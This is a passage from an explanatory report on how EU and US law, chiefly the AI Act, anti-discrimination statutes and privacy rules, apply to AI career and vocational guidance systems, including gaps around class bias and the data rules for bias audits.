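A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, checks past decisions for unusual patterns or prepares for a later assessment. Software that sorts applications by the course applied for could qualify. The European Commission does not treat a specific recommendation as preparatory, so a tool that recommends a particular course for a particular person could not be exempt.

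This exemption is never available to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and the Commission's examples include preferences and interests. Nearly every personalised guidance system therefore profiles its users. The rule applies only to systems already on the list, so profiling the teenager does not by itself make her inventory high-risk.

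A system stays on the list even if a human makes the final decision. The Austrian court cleared the AMS job-chances model under data-protection law because advisers could overrule it, but the power to overrule would not by itself exempt a similar model from the AI Act. A developer who claims the exemption has to document the reasons before launch, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities on request.

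### What the duties are, and when they start

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct any bias. The developer must also document the system, keep logs, provide for human oversight and test accuracy. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Someone who receives a decision with serious effects can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

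The Act does not require demographic parity, equal opportunity or any other measure from the fairness literature, and it sets no maximum gap between men and women. Technical standards may eventually give developers more specific guidance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.

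None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date for the education and employment categories to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A private agency could therefore launch a vacancy recommender in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if it did not significantly change the design. It's unclear whether retraining the model on new clicks would count as a significant change. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a separate AI Act duty, in force since August 2026, requires telling people they are talking to a chatbot unless this is obvious.

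The amended Act also helps equality bodies get evidence by letting them ask the authority that supervises AI systems for documents created under the Act. The authority must obtain these from the developer or user where necessary. Global Witness had to infer how Facebook's system behaved from the audiences of its own advertisements. An equality body investigating a high-risk system should eventually be able to read the developer's bias tests as well.

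### American state and city rules

Most American rules on automated employment decisions concern hiring, and only parts of them reach advice.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of tools that substantially help employers or employment agencies screen candidates for a job or promotion. The audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or class. The city's guidance excludes tools that only find potential candidates and invite them to apply. A recommender that suggests vacancies to someone who hasn't applied seems to fall outside the law for the same reason.

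Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion or selection for training and apprenticeships. An employer's internal career tool could fall under this rule if the employer uses it to select people for training. Illinois also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, one of the few rules anywhere that names a specific proxy.

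California's regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, come closest to covering job recommendation. They cover sex and age, apply to employment agencies as well as employers, and list targeted job advertising among their examples. None of the three sets of rules covers a school's interest inventory or a chatbot that suggests occupations, unless an employer or agency uses the result.

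### Where class is missing

| | Sex | Age | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law on work and vocational guidance | Protected | Protected, with more exceptions | Not protected |
| US schools with federal funding | Title IX | Age Discrimination Act of 1975 | Not protected |
| US employment agencies | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Age Discrimination in Employment Act, from age 40 | Not protected |

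A system that suggests law to a surgeon's daughter and secretarial work to a cleaner's daughter with the same grades may therefore break no discrimination law, even if it uses their parents' jobs directly. The cleaner's daughter might have a claim if the suggestions also differ by ethnic origin, which is protected. This can happen when a system uses postcodes, because a postcode can indicate both class and ethnic origin. Poor pupils from the ethnic majority would not have this claim.

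Some national laws offer more. France bans discrimination based on a person's particular vulnerability due to their economic situation, and on their place of residence, which could cover a postcode. In Scotland and Wales, certain public bodies must consider how their strategic decisions affect socio-economic inequality, but this duty doesn't give an individual pupil a claim over a bad suggestion.

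The AI Act may apply to class bias indirectly, because its bias checks cover effects on fundamental rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on social origin and property. However, the passages the European Commission quotes on discrimination in education and employment mention women, age groups, disabled people and others, but not poor people. A developer who tested only for the groups mentioned there would overlook class bias.

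### Collecting the data for an audit

Privacy law in the EU mostly does not stop developers from testing for bias by sex, age or class, although developers sometimes say it does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally bars organisations from processing special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex, age and parents' occupation are not on that list.

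Data about a person's class background are personal data. A guidance service needs a legal basis for collecting them, must tell people the purpose, and may keep only what it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. For an audit, a broad category such as "professional" or "manual" would usually work as well as a parent's exact job title and employer. Consent is an uncertain basis in a school, where a pupil may not feel free to refuse, so a voluntary question that is easy to skip is safer than a compulsory one. Reusing data collected for another purpose, such as a family's application for free school meals, needs separate justification.

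An auditor who wants to study combinations such as working-class women from an ethnic minority needs special-category data, here ethnicity. In 2026 the European Union widened the permission to process such data for this purpose. Developers of high-risk AI systems may process it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use those systems, and developers of other AI systems, may do so under similar limits. The permission already applies, but it creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

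The conditions are strict. The organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must secure the data, restrict access, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. It may not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it, which could complicate an independent audit. The method that splits each answer into two meaningless numbers might help, but the law might still treat those numbers as personal data when another party holds them, however sound the cryptography is.

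In the United States, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires schools to get a parent's written consent before making a pupil answer an Education Department-funded survey that asks about family income, with an exception for income questions used to check eligibility. For other surveys that ask about income, schools generally have to notify parents and let them opt out. The law's list of sensitive subjects doesn't include parents' occupation or education, which is one more reason to prefer them as measures of class.
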